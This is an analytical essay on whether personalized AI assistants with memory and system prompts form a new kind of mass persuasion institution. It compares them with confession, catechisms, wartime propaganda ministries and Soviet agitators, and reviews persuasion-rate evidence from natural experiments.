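# Are personalized AI assistants a new kind of mass persuasion institution?

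## What the question asks, and how a personalized assistant works

A personalized assistant is a conversational AI system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that adapts its answers to information it has or infers about the user. People ask these systems about their work, health and marriages, and sometimes about their vote, and a few companies decide how the systems behave. Assistants can therefore be compared with older organisations that set out to change what whole populations believed, above all state propaganda ministries and churches. Assistants may be a new kind of institution for changing minds, or they may do what ministries and churches did, but more cheaply.

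A mass persuasion institution is a lasting organisation that tries to shape the beliefs of a large population under some common direction. This definition excludes a bestselling author, and also an advertising market in which thousands of rival firms pull buyers in different directions. Such institutions differ in four respects. Reach is how many people an institution addresses, and how often. Adaptivity is how much the message changes to suit each recipient. Trust is how readily people accept what the institution tells them without checking. Direction is how much power an owner or ruler has to set what the institution says to everyone.

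Older persuaders tended to give up either central direction or private, adaptive conversation. A radio speech reaches millions of people in the same words. A priest or a party canvasser can answer one person's doubts, but the bishop or party chairman isn't there to direct what they say. A personalized assistant would arguably be new if it combined central direction with private, adaptive conversation, and had enough reach and trust to matter.

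The word "tries" in the definition causes some trouble, because an assistant can persuade people without anyone intending it to. A company that sells help with spreadsheets may have no wish to change anyone's politics. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) therefore defines AI persuasion without reference to intent, as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. One of its cases is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, a belief that nobody at Google wanted the chatbot to spread. But an assistant is an institution of the kind a ministry was only if someone directs its persuasion, or its owner is at least able and willing to do so.

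Writers also disagree about what counts as persuasion. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves the word for changing minds by giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, and calls it manipulation when the speaker bypasses that process through deception. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, define it more broadly, as any message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, whether or not the message is informative. They exclude bribes and force. In practice, most experiments follow the broader definition, since they measure whether an opinion changed and often can't show whether a good reason changed it. Propaganda is persuasion that an organisation carries out for a cause or a ruler, and it may be true or false. DellaVigna and Gentzkow recount an old dispute about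 it. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in 1922 that citizens who must judge matters they have never seen are largely at the mercy of those who describe them. Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, replied in 1928 that even slanted messages often carry information.

### The layers of personalization

A language model's output depends on its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and its context (the text it processes before it answers). Everyone who uses a given version of an assistant normally shares the same weights, so personalization happens mostly in the context.

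A personalized assistant is built on a model's weights, which a company sets by training the model on a vast body of text and then training it further to behave in a certain way. The company controls this second stage, called post-training, which shapes the model's manner, its refusals and how it handles disputed questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. They should obey developers (firms that build products on the model) and users, except in specified categories that call for a refusal or a safer reply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm and illegality. They can override the defaults, including truthfulness and objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI also concedes that its released models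 do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*, partly because training sometimes teaches unintended behaviour.

The system prompt comes next. It is a set of standing instructions that a product's operator places in the context before the user's first message. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT, while a bank that builds a customer-service bot on the same model is the operator of that bot. Users ordinarily don't see this text. An owner can rewrite it in minutes, and some have. OpenAI has pledged never to use system prompts to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The pledge does not bind other developers who build on the model, and like any company's promise about its own conduct, it depends on the company keeping it.

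Users write the third layer, which ChatGPT calls custom instructions. It consists of a few lines on what the assistant should know about them and how it should answer. The fourth layer is memory, which is written mostly by the software. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, mostly things that users had asked it to remember. A year later OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and writes its own description of the user, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory system around that process. In the company's example, a diver asks what to buy for an underwater flash. The assistant gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names a specific part, based on the camera, housing and lights that the diver mentioned in earlier chats.

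*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, shows that a chatbot can be personalized by adding some paragraphs about the user to its system prompt. Participants talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, a model summarized all the sessions at the end of each day, and the researchers pasted the summary into the next day's prompt. For another group, they pasted in a character sketch that a model had written from a questionnaire, turning a score of four out of five on some scale into a phrase such as "often stays on task".

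Users have only partial control over ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources (past chats, saved notes, files, and connected accounts such as Gmail) and the switches for turning them off. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it may leave things out. The list of sources that sometimes appears under an answer may also be incomplete. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again doesn't delete the underlying chat or file. Administrators of a company's account and parents of a linked teenager can also manage memory settings.

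The owner of a personalized assistant sets its direction in the system prompt, and the model adapts the wording to each user's history. Changing one sentence in the prompt changes the instruction for everyone. Unlike a ministry or church, the owner needs no editors or preachers to pass the message on, so nobody in between can soften it. But the model may not carry out the instruction reliably, given what OpenAI concedes about its own training.

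### Three things called adaptation

Discussions of "personalized persuasion" conflate three processes that work differently. Suppose a city wants residents to back a new tram line. If it sends car owners a leaflet about shorter traffic jams, it is using profile tailoring, which fits a message to facts known beforehand about a person, such as age, party or personality. If a shopkeeper objects that the building work will close her street, and an assistant answers with the construction timetable for that street, that is responsiveness, which a leaflet cannot offer. If she asks four months later why sales are down, and the assistant uses details it stored about her shop, her street and her worries about rent, it is drawing on accumulated memory.

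Evidence about profile tailoring, responsiveness or accumulated memory is only weak evidence about the other two. Political campaigns have used profile tailoring for decades, and researchers have tested it often. The large AI trials find that it adds little persuasive effect. Any study that compares a chat with a leaflet tests responsiveness together with every other difference between the two. Accumulated memory is the newest of the three and the hardest to study, because it takes time to build up. Akbulut and colleagues separated its effect from that of profile tailoring, but their 992 participants were getting relationship advice, and no one was trying to persuade them of anything. The comparison group also used a chatbot that responded to what people had just said, so the trial could not measure the effect of responsiveness.

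### How researchers measure an effect

The simplest measure of persuasion is a shift in percentage points. If support for a party rises from 50% to 52%, the shift is two points. Researchers also ask people to place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the average movement in points, but the two kinds of points aren't equivalent. Opponents of a policy who move from 20 to 30 on the scale still oppose it, and perhaps none of them will vote differently.

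Studies that use different scales often report standard deviations instead. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it is 25 points, a shift of five points is 0.2 standard deviations. The unit is also useful for judging what a study could have missed. Akbulut and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so they might easily have missed a smaller effect of memory.

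Neither measure takes account of how many people received the message, or of how many already agreed with it. The persuasion rate does both. It is the share of people not already persuaded whom exposure to a message converts, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow use it to put studies of advertisements, canvassing and television on one footing:

f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the persuader wants, and eT and eC are the shares of those groups that received the message. Finally, y0 is the share that would have done what the persuader wants without any message. When researchers can't observe y0, they use yC instead.

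The formula follows from dividing the people who act in either group into those who would have acted anyway, y0, and the converts. The share of converts is the exposed share times the unpersuaded share, 1 − y0, times f. Subtracting the control group's total from the treatment group's cancels y0 except in the term (1 − y0). For example, a message might reach 40% of the treatment group and none of the control group, with support for a party at 52% in the treatment group and 50% in the control group. The effect per person reached is then 0.02/0.40 = 0.05. Half the population already supported the party, so dividing by 0.50 gives f = 0.10. The message converted 10% of the people it reached who were open to conversion, five times the raw difference of two percentage points. In a more extreme example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, mailers raise turnout by only one point, but f is 50% because only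 a tenth of the group received them and 80% were going to vote anyway.

The persuasion rate depends on two assumptions. The first is that the message drives nobody away. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) sorts the people who receive a message into those it converts, those who already agreed and those it could never convert. The rate leaves out those who already agreed, because the message could not have converted them. If the message does drive some people away, the calculation gives only a lower limit on the share converted. The second assumption is that exposure is random, or close to it, which is seldom true outside an experiment. An earlier paper by Jun and Lee, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, showed that the commonly used measure often overstates the true rate. Published rates are good enough to tell 1% from 15%, but I would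 not rely on them for much finer distinctions.

The rate deliberately excludes reach, so comparisons between institutions have to account for reach separately. A broadcaster that reaches 90% of an evenly split population and converts 10% of the persuadable people it reaches moves opinion by 4.5 points. An institution with twice that conversion rate that reaches only 10% of the same population moves opinion by 1 point.

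### Two positions on what AI changes

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the testing organisation METR, published *Risks from AI persuasion* in 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. She argues that persuasion is limited by a shortage of personalized interaction time. She grants that advertisements and canvassers barely influence people, and that evolution should have left humans hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers. Friends and spouses probably have much more influence, but a campaign can't give every voter that kind of relationship. Software that people talk to for months might have an influence closer to that of "an opinionated and charismatic spouse". Barnes suggests that an assistant could earn the necessary trust by being right, day after day, about things its users can check, so that they come to rely on it for things they can't.

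Burtell and Woodside also point out that an AI system does not tire, costs less per contact than a person, and can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may wait months for the next appointment, while an assistant can raise the subject whenever it is most likely to help. They see weaknesses too, since an AI has no body or first-hand experience and people may distrust the company behind it. Their evidence that personal messages persuade best is thin, because it comes from market research in which customers said they liked personalized recommendations, which doesn't show that the recommendations changed their minds.

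Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study media and communication, take the opposite position. Their paper *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) argued that producing messages was never the hard part, because attention is finite, most people see very little misinformation, and those who do see it mostly went looking for it. Reaching people also costs money, however cheap the text becomes. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) extends the case to persuasion in general, arguing that people come to politics with loyalties formed early in life, distrust those who want something from them, and adjust their views only slightly in response to new information. In one experiment it cites, about 1.7 million persuadable American voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts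 that AI will reinforce people's existing habits more than it transforms them.

Research on canvassing partly supports both sides. In a 1998 election in New Haven that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review, a visit at the door had a persuasion rate of 15.6% for getting people to vote, compared with 1.0% for mailed cards with the same content. That looks like an effect of Barnes's missing resource. But getting people to vote is different from changing whom they vote for, and Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on vote choice in American general elections. Barnes can correctly answer that a few minutes on a doorstep are very different from months of daily conversation, but her case then depends on the comparison with spouses, for which she admits good data are hard to get.

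The sceptics' case has the same gap. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then mislead them. They also considered language models severely limited by having no direct information about their users, but ChatGPT gained a memory feature the following April. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Simon and Altay also argue that mass persuasion sometimes succeeds, as when the public accepts what geologists say about the continents, because a record of competence has built trust, which is also how Barnes's assistant gains its influence.

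By September 2026 the two sides had moved closer. Simon now accepts that AI systems persuade well in experiments, but he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting people's attention is harder. The disagreement has shifted from f in the formula towards e, and towards how long any change lasts. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most existing studies measure attitude change under enforced exposure, so they cannot settle this disagreement. When participants are paid to argue with a chatbot, for example, the study doesn't show whether they would otherwise have given it their attention.

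Evidence for the views of Barnes and of Burtell and Woodside would have to come from people who use assistants by choice. It would show that their opinions moved in the direction an assistant's owner had chosen, that long-standing users moved further than new ones, and that the change was still present some months later. The sceptics' case would be stronger if people seldom raised contested subjects with their assistants, discounted or abandoned an assistant that promoted a particular view, or returned to their old views within weeks. OpenAI released its 2026 memory system to paying users in the United States first. A staggered release like that could serve as a natural experiment, in which an accident of history or geography takes the place of random assignment, if someone had been recording the opinions of users with and without the system.

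## Historical records: how propaganda ministries and churches reached people

The Catholic Church ran a system of private, adaptive conversation long before any government had a propaganda ministry. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, an assembly of bishops under Pope Innocent III, ordered every Christian past childhood to confess to a priest at least once a year and to take communion at Easter. Anyone who refused could be barred from church and denied a Christian burial. In principle, the rule reached nearly every adult in western Europe, though only once a year. It lasted into the twentieth century, when one American parish still warned its congregation when only a week of the Easter season remained.

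Canon 21, the decree that contains the rule, compares the confessor to a doctor. He should ask about the circumstances of the sinner and the sin before giving advice. A confessor could therefore respond to each person in a way that a preacher could not, and if he stayed in a village for years, he also built up some memory of his parishioners. But hearing 500 adult parishioners for ten minutes each took a priest more than 80 hours, most of it in the weeks before Easter.

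Parishioners had reasons to be frank with their confessor. The Church taught that his absolution carried God's forgiveness, and the Fourth Lateran Council threatened any priest who revealed a confession with removal from office and lifelong penance in a monastery. Parishioners also had a reason to hold back, because he was a neighbour who might know the people they had wronged. The secrecy rule matters for the comparison with assistants because it barred priests from passing confessions on to the rest of the Church. A bishop could tell his priests what to ask, but he could not lawfully find out what a particular person had answered.

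### Sermons, catechisms and missions

Sermons reached people more often than confession did, but everyone in the building heard the same words. Martin Luther and his fellow reformers relied on preaching at first. According to the historian Gerald Strauss in *Capturing Hearts and Minds in the German Reformation*, the riots and peasant revolts of the mid-1520s made them doubt that preaching would hold people for long, so they turned to training the young by repetition. They followed Aristotle's theory that repeated acts become habits and habits become character. The theory fitted badly with Luther's theology. In 1523 he had written that rulers could make people obey "with the mouth and the hand" but could not compel the heart.

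The main tool of this training was the catechism, a short book of basic doctrine that learners studied and usually memorized. Luther wrote two after a disappointing inspection of Saxon parishes in 1528 and 1529. According to Atherton (2017), in *Power and Persuasion*, they went through 484 known editions by 1600 and sold more than 600,000 copies. The most popular Catholic rivals were by Peter Canisius, a Jesuit, and had appeared in at least 357 editions by his death in 1597. Flowers (2021), in *The Reform of Christian Doctrine in the Catechisms of Peter Canisius*, notes that the first came out in 1555 under the patronage of Ferdinand of Habsburg, soon to be Holy Roman Emperor. Copies sold are only a rough guide to how many people the catechisms reached, because one copy could serve a whole classroom or go unread.

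Catechism writers adapted their message to groups of people rather than to individuals. Atherton describes small catechisms for children and "simple folk", intermediate ones for educated adults and advanced pupils, and large ones for clergy and teachers. This is profile tailoring by age and education. The writers also allowed for local politics. Elector Frederick III of the Palatinate leaned towards the Reformed faith (Calvin's branch of Protestantism), but most of his subjects were Lutheran, so the catechism he commissioned had to avoid offending either side. Most catechisms also left out instructions on ritual, which let villages keep customs that strict theologians disliked. Atherton concludes that catechisms did less to separate the rival churches than historians have supposed. If that is right, the writers reached more people partly by not requiring them to agree on every disputed doctrine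 or give up local customs.

People trusted these teachers unevenly. Roeber (1999), in *Official and Nonofficial Piety and Ritual in Early Lutheranism*, argues that by the end of the sixteenth century many ordinary Germans saw the Lutheran pastor as a servant of the prince whose job was to keep them orderly and productive. They resisted compulsory catechism lessons. Hymns were much better received. Printers had issued more than 200 Lutheran collections by 1575, and families chose to sing from them at home.

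The word "propaganda" comes from the Sacra Congregatio de Propaganda Fide (Congregation for the Propagation of the Faith), a committee of cardinals with a small staff in Rome, which Pope Gregory XV founded in 1622. It directed Catholic missions in Protestant Europe and overseas, and within a few years it had its own printing press and a college for training missionaries. It reached many countries but only a small share of their people. China, for example, had perhaps 200,000 Catholics around 1700, in a population of well over 100 million.

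In 1659 the Congregation told missionaries bound for East Asia not to make people give up their customs unless these plainly offended religion or morals. But the missionaries had to judge each custom themselves, and a letter to Rome and back could take years. Jesuits in China let converts go on honouring their ancestors and Confucius, which helped them win the trust of educated Chinese. Rival orders called this idolatry, and Pope Clement XI condemned the ceremonies in 1704 and again in 1715. His envoy to China then softened the ruling with eight concessions, which Benedict XIV withdrew in 1742. By then the emperor, offended by Rome's ruling, had turned against the missions. Rome had the authority to set the message, but it took decades to make its own missionaries deliver it, and the version it insisted on was less persuasive than the Jesuits' version.

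### Ministries and their speakers

President Woodrow Wilson created the Committee on Public Information in April 1917, days after the United States entered the First World War. Its chairman was George Creel, a newspaper editor. The Committee on Public Information (1920) described its work as educational and said it had avoided the word "propaganda" because people associated the word with German lies. It issued news releases, films, posters and about 75 million pamphlets within the country. Its most unusual branch was the Four Minute Men, volunteers who spoke in cinemas during intermissions, and later in churches, union halls, lumber camps and Indian reservations.

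By the committee's count, 75,000 of these speakers gave 755,190 speeches in about 18 months, to audiences totalling 314 million. It had reports for about 505,000 of the speeches and estimated the rest. The total also counts attendances rather than people. The country had about 110 million inhabitants, and a regular cinema-goer appears in the figures many times. (History Matters, a teaching site on American history, gives 7.5 million speeches, ten times the official number.)

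For each campaign, the committee in Washington sent out a bulletin with main points, lines of argument and a sample talk, and each volunteer then wrote his own speech. The committee wanted him to sound like himself, but within "policy limits", so that the original message "may not be lost in transmission through the speaker". Most speakers at lodges and unions belonged to the organisation they addressed. For immigrants, the committee organised 23 societies and leagues, each with a message for its own group. In schools, pupils wrote their own war-bond speeches and competed to deliver them. These methods all fitted the message to an audience, but a four-minute talk in a cinema gave listeners no chance to reply.

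The speakers drew their credibility from the government and from being local. Before a man spoke, a slide on the screen identified him as having the government's authority. A chairman needed written endorsements from three prominent bankers, professionals or businessmen to set up a branch. Washington spent about $101,600 on the whole organisation, while state offices, local chairmen and the speakers bore costs that the committee put at more than $2.5 million.

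Germany's National Socialist government, which set up a propaganda ministry under Joseph Goebbels in March 1933, controlled its intermediaries much more tightly. SwissEduc, a Swiss teaching site, describes three methods of controlling the press: the Editors' Law of October 1933 made journalism a public task under state regulation, the party's publishing house bought up most newspapers, directly or indirectly, and the ministry gave editors instructions at daily press conferences. Journalists who ignored the instructions risked expulsion from the profession, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Joseph Goebbels Speaks to the Editors-in-Chief of the German Press*.

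Some of the instructions to German editors survive. The Otago Daily Times' *Germany's "Free" Press* (1934) reported from Berlin that November that editors were to emphasize that the conflict with the churches was settled, although it was not. The secret orders for 22 June 1941, the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union, opened with a phrase about the "criminal double crossing policy of the Bolsheviks" (Goebbels 1941, *Goebbels's New Propaganda Guidelines*). In the same year, a confidential bulletin in the German Propaganda Archive's *Items from the Zeitschriften-Dienst* offered editors a service of ready-made political quotations to help them vary their writing, since they had to write on political themes nearly every day.

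Radio needed fewer intermediaries than newspapers. In August 1933 manufacturers brought out the Volksempfänger, or people's receiver, at a fixed price of 76 marks, and a smaller set followed in 1938 at 35. The number of radio licences in Germany rose from about 4 million in 1933 to about 16 million during the war. A broadcast could not adapt to individual listeners, and Goebbels worried about losing the audience. He told radio managers in 1933 that above all they must not be boring, and light music came to fill much of the schedule.

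The party tried to supply the personal contact that radio lacked. It sent its speakers confidential bulletins, which they turned into thousands of individual speeches, according to the German Propaganda Archive's *Redner-Schnellinformation*. A handbook that Franz H. Huber compiled for local propaganda leaders lists face-to-face propaganda and care for the wounded alongside posters and slide shows. According to an organisational guide in the archive, the party's propaganda leader in each region also ran the ministry's local office. Yet much of the structure existed mainly on paper. In 1942 an official pressed for a scheme to coordinate the propaganda of every association, down to gardening clubs and fire brigades, but the archive comments that this generally did not happen under the pressures of war.

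The Soviet Communist Party came closest to combining central direction with conversation. *Modernization of Party Propaganda in the USSR* explains that propaganda, in the strict Soviet sense, meant teaching theory to party members. Agitation meant explaining policy and news to everyone else. Agitators did much of this work by talking to small groups at their own factory or collective farm. Western estimates from around 1950 put their number at about two million. The sociologist Alex Inkeles (1950) devoted a whole part of *Public Opinion in Soviet Russia*, his study of what he called mass persuasion, to these agitators.

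An agitator was supposed to answer his workmates' questions, and they were supposed to listen because they knew him. East Germany's ruling party, the SED, copied the system and explained the reasoning in rules from the mid-1950s. The rules called for an agitator in every work team. According to them, agitators whose own work set an example had authority with their colleagues, and a well-mixed group of agitators made "differentiated" agitation possible, with different approaches to manual workers, office staff and professionals. But an agitator could lose standing if he had to defend a claim about food supplies to people who had just come from an empty shop.

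In practice many agitators did not converse at all. At a party meeting in January 1941, participants complained that too many agitators read the newspaper aloud instead of explaining it or taking questions. A Ukrainian official added that only the best-trained agitators could understand the journal written for them. Georgy Aleksandrov, who ran the party's propaganda directorate, agreed and said the journal's editors seemed to think that agitators were "people's commissars", the Soviet title for government ministers.

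### The people in between

Confessors and agitators adapted to individuals, which is the main reason to doubt that assistants are entirely new. But adapting took more human labour than any institution could sustain for long. For example, the Four Minute Men ran 36 campaigns, and their 755,190 speeches come to about 50,000 hours of talk, or 40 minutes for each volunteer. If they had instead given every American a private four-minute conversation on each of the 36 subjects, each volunteer would have had to talk for about 3,500 hours, close to two years of full-time work. They spoke to an average of more than 400 people at a time, which left them no chance to answer individual listeners.

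The people who adapted the message could also change its content or fail to pass it on. *Basel's Rural Pastors as Mediators of Confessional and Social Discipline* (Burnett, 2000) follows fewer than thirty parishes around the Swiss city of Basel through the sixteenth century. In 1543 the authorities ordered monthly catechism services. Nobody seems to have held them, and by the 1550s the order had been forgotten. Monthly services began only around 1588. In 1598 a rural pastor named Jacob Ryter opposed the church leadership's plan to alter the catechism. Three years later another clergyman reported that his congregation still recited the Ten Commandments, the Creed and the Lord's Prayer in the old wording, though a colleague had had some success teaching the new wording to young people. Villagers also used a name meaning roughly "snitch" for the elders who were supposed to report their neighbours'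 moral offences.

Intermediaries could make a message harsher as well as milder, and what people heard reliably varied from place to place. A ruler who wanted a new doctrine taught in every village needed hundreds or thousands of people to agree, or at least comply, and each of them had some power to delay.

An assistant reaches people without a priest as intermediary, and a conversation with it costs far less than an hour of a priest's time. The company's own staff can still refuse an instruction, but they are few compared with a clergy. The model may still carry out an instruction badly, but it isn't under the social pressure a priest faces from living among his parishioners and needing their good opinion.

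The assistant's owner also loses the trust that human intermediaries brought, which was part of the reason bishops and party secretaries used them. People believed the agitator because of his record at work, and the Four Minute Man because three prominent citizens had endorsed him. An assistant has to earn trust some other way, perhaps through the daily usefulness that Barnes describes. But the owner gains access to what people say. A confessor kept what he heard to himself, while an assistant's accumulated memory is stored on the company's computers, and the company can use it to decide what to say next unless law or its own rules prevent it.

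### Records of failure

Churches and regimes both sent people to check whether their teaching had worked, and the results often dismayed them. In Lutheran visitations, according to the University of Jena's research magazine, Lichtgedanken, the ruler sent theologians and officials from town to town to call the priests together and question them from a printed guide. Their reports fill German archives. In the Palatinate, a visitation ordered in 1556 produced a long survey of local conditions. German History in Documents and Images notes that the prince and his councillors put their hopes in schools because they did not expect to win over adults who had known the old order.

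Strauss spent six years on such records for his book *Luther's House of Learning* (1978) and concluded that the effort had failed. Cedric Ward, in *Book Reviews*, quotes his verdict that a century of Protestantism had brought "little or no change in the common religious conscience" or in how ordinary people lived. Strauss offered several explanations. The reformers taught both that human nature was depraved and that education could transform it. Pastors confused many people by telling them that good works could not save them and then demanding good works. The church also lost its early popular support as it became more bureaucratic and closer to the ruling class.

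Other historians objected to the evidence. Visitors went looking for faults, so their reports may have described an ignorant village at length and passed over a satisfactory one. Records also varied by region. In *Successes and Failures in the German Reformation*, James Kittelson (1982) responded to Strauss with records from Strasbourg that showed considerably more success. Brown (2005), in *Singing the Gospel*, instead studied hymns in Joachimsthal, a Lutheran mining town in Bohemia. According to Westermeyer's (2006) review of the book, Lutheran identity survived there for another generation after the Catholic Habsburgs took over the town in the seventeenth century, mainly because families kept singing at home. Strauss also praised the book. However, Joachimsthal had an unusually gifted pastor and cantor, and evidence from one town cannot establish what happened in thousands of villages.

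Much of the disagreement is about what would count as success. Strauss asked whether the reformers had remade people's characters, as they said they wanted to, a standard almost any institution would fail. Brown asked whether people had made the faith their own, and a family that keeps its hymns under a hostile ruler has plainly done so. Burnett cites research on the Palatinate in which most Protestants outwardly did what the church expected but showed no clear signs of having absorbed its values. The records fit a church that could change what people recited, sang and called themselves, but had much less power over how they behaved. Catholic bishops had similar troubles. According to the University of Warwick, a bishop named Barbarigo found uneducated priests and laypeople on his tours of inspection.

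From 1939, the SD, the security service of the SS, secretly collected remarks that informants overheard in shops, trains and workplaces, and sent the Nazi leadership a summary of the public mood every few days. In the first years of the war, the reports describe widespread enthusiasm for German victories. After the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, they describe people who no longer believed the newspapers and checked them against soldiers' letters, rumours and foreign radio. The regime had made listening to foreign stations a crime in 1939, and people could be sentenced to death for repeating what they heard. Goebbels thought the reports were defeatist. The SD restricted their circulation in 1943, and they ended in 1944.

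These reports could understate discontent, because Germans had good reason to watch what they said, or overstate it, because the SD had an interest in finding dangers that justified its work. Still, a security service seems unlikely to have invented so much disbelief in its own government's news. The reports suggest that people accepted the ministry's account while events agreed with it and discounted it when they could see otherwise. They did not necessarily stop obeying, and most soldiers fought on until 1945. The Soviet authorities also compiled secret mood reports, called *svodki*. *Svodki and Popular Opinion in Stalinist Leningrad* (Rimmel, 1999) uses them to study how propaganda and popular opinion were related.

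We cannot calculate a persuasion rate from the visitors' and informants' reports, because neither group could observe what people would have believed without the sermons or broadcasts. The reports are better evidence of how each institution was built, and the table compares the institutions on the four features.

| Institution | Reach | Adaptivity | Trust | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly confession, from 1215 | Nearly all adults in western Europe, once a year | High: one priest, one person | Strong in the sacrament, less so in the particular priest | Weak: superiors could not hear the conversation |
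| Catechisms, sixteenth century | Over 600,000 copies of Luther's; at least 357 editions of Canisius's | Low: versions by age and education | Mixed: resistance to compulsory lessons | Strong over the text, weak over the teaching |
| Congregation for the Propagation of the Faith, from 1622 | Worldwide but thin | High where missionaries adopted local customs | Depended on the missionary's standing | Strong in law, slow in practice |
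| Four Minute Men, 1917–1918 | About 314 million attendances | Low to moderate: volunteers wrote their own talks | Local standing plus government authority | Strong over topics, looser over wording |
| German propaganda ministry, from 1933 | About 16 million radio licences in wartime | Low on radio, some in local speeches | High during victories, much lower after Stalingrad | Very strong over press and radio |
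| Soviet agitators, around 1950 | About two million agitators in workplaces and on farms | High in principle, often low in practice | Rested on standing with workmates | Strong over the line, weaker over its delivery |

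## Natural experiments: how much past propaganda and religious teaching changed minds

Over the past two decades, economists and political scientists have looked for cases in which some people received a message and others missed it for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Church inspectors and SD informants had no such comparison. The effects these researchers estimate range from almost none to prejudice that was still detectable half a century later.

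### Accidents of reach, reform and timing

Hills weaken FM radio signals, so one village may have clear reception while the next has almost none. Villagers don't choose their reception, so if the villages are otherwise alike, a later difference in their behavior is evidence of what the broadcasts did. But engineers tend to build transmitters near cities, and city people often voted differently from farmers before anyone owned a radio. Researchers therefore try to compare places of similar size at similar distances from a transmitter, so that the remaining differences in reception come only from terrain.

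School reforms can serve as natural experiments because different places adopt them at different times. Suppose that churchgoing among young adults falls from 30% to 24% in a state that has just made religion lessons optional, and from 28% to 25% in a neighbouring state that still requires them. The first state's six-point fall includes the effect of anything that was reducing churchgoing in both states. Subtracting the neighbour's three-point fall leaves three points as the estimated effect of the reform. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the reform churchgoing would have changed by the same amount in both states. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the two states had been moving in parallel before the reform.

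Both designs measure whether a message was available, not whether anyone paid attention to it. Often nobody recorded the size of the audience, so the estimated effect on a listener is only as accurate as the guess about how many people listened.

Selb and Munzert (2018) discuss two further problems in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, their study of Hitler's campaign speeches. People from a neighbouring county may attend a rally and take the message home. Using that county as a comparison then makes the estimated effect too small, because it was partly exposed to the speech too. County vote totals also don't reveal whose behaviour changed. If the Nazi share of the vote rose after a visit, Hitler may have converted his audience, loyal supporters may have gone home and persuaded their neighbours, or Nazi violence around the event may have frightened opponents into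 staying away from the polls.

### Typical persuasion rates

DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review makes these studies easier to compare by converting many results into persuasion rates (the share of people not already persuaded whom a message persuades). For doorstep canvassing in New Haven, a 2.4-point difference in turnout becomes a persuasion rate of 15.6%. In the group that canvassers tried to visit, 47.2% voted, against 44.8% in the control group. The canvassers spoke to 27.9% of their group and to nobody in the control group, so the difference per person reached is 0.024/0.279 = 0.086. Since 44.8% would have voted anyway, only 55.2% were open to persuasion, so the persuasion rate is 0.086/0.552 = 0.156.

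The middle step, adjusting for the share of people reached, is the most prone to error. Had the canvassers reached only 20% of their group, the same votes would imply a rate of 22%. The New Haven canvassers recorded whom they reached, but with television it is often unclear who watched. The economists DellaVigna and Kaplan studied the American channel Fox News, which by 2000 was available on cable in only some towns. They estimated that it had persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending largely on whom they counted as a viewer. The review gives the rate as 11.6%.

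Most of the review's other rates for news media and voting lie between 2% and 20%. An independent Russian television channel that opposed the government in 1999 had a rate of 7.7%. A free subscription to the *Washington Post* had a rate of 19.5%, though that estimate is imprecise. Newspaper endorsements seem to persuade more when they are less predictable. The rate was 2.0% when the *New York Times* endorsed a Democrat, as its readers expected, and 6.5% for a less expected endorsement by the *Denver Post*. Readers apparently discount advice they could have guessed from the adviser's loyalties, which matters for any persuader whose owner has a known position.

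These rates describe a single choice, usually made within weeks or months of the message, in countries where voters could also hear the other side. They are a fair guide to campaigns but a poor one to propaganda ministries and churches, which had years to persuade people and often tried to silence their rivals.

### When rivals could answer

Germany offers the clearest test of the effect of controlling a medium, because control of its radio changed within weeks. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses predicted signal strength to compare districts with better and worse access to radio. Before 1933 the government controlled the stations, largely kept the Nazis off the air and broadcast political news favourable to itself. The Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could receive these broadcasts. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January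 1933, and his government took over the stations. By the election of 5 March, access to radio was helping the Nazis instead.

The reversal makes this evidence unusually strong. If districts with good reception differed from the rest in some lasting way the researchers had missed, such as wealth or education, that difference would have had to help the Nazis' opponents until January and the Nazis from February. The simpler explanation is that listeners moved towards whoever controlled the broadcasts. This is the closest historical case to the owner of an AI assistant changing its message for all users at once, and some effect was visible within five weeks.

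However, the new government was also arresting opponents and closing their newspapers that February. Listeners with better reception heard more of the government's message while they were losing other sources. The study therefore can't show how well the same broadcasts would have worked against a free opposition.

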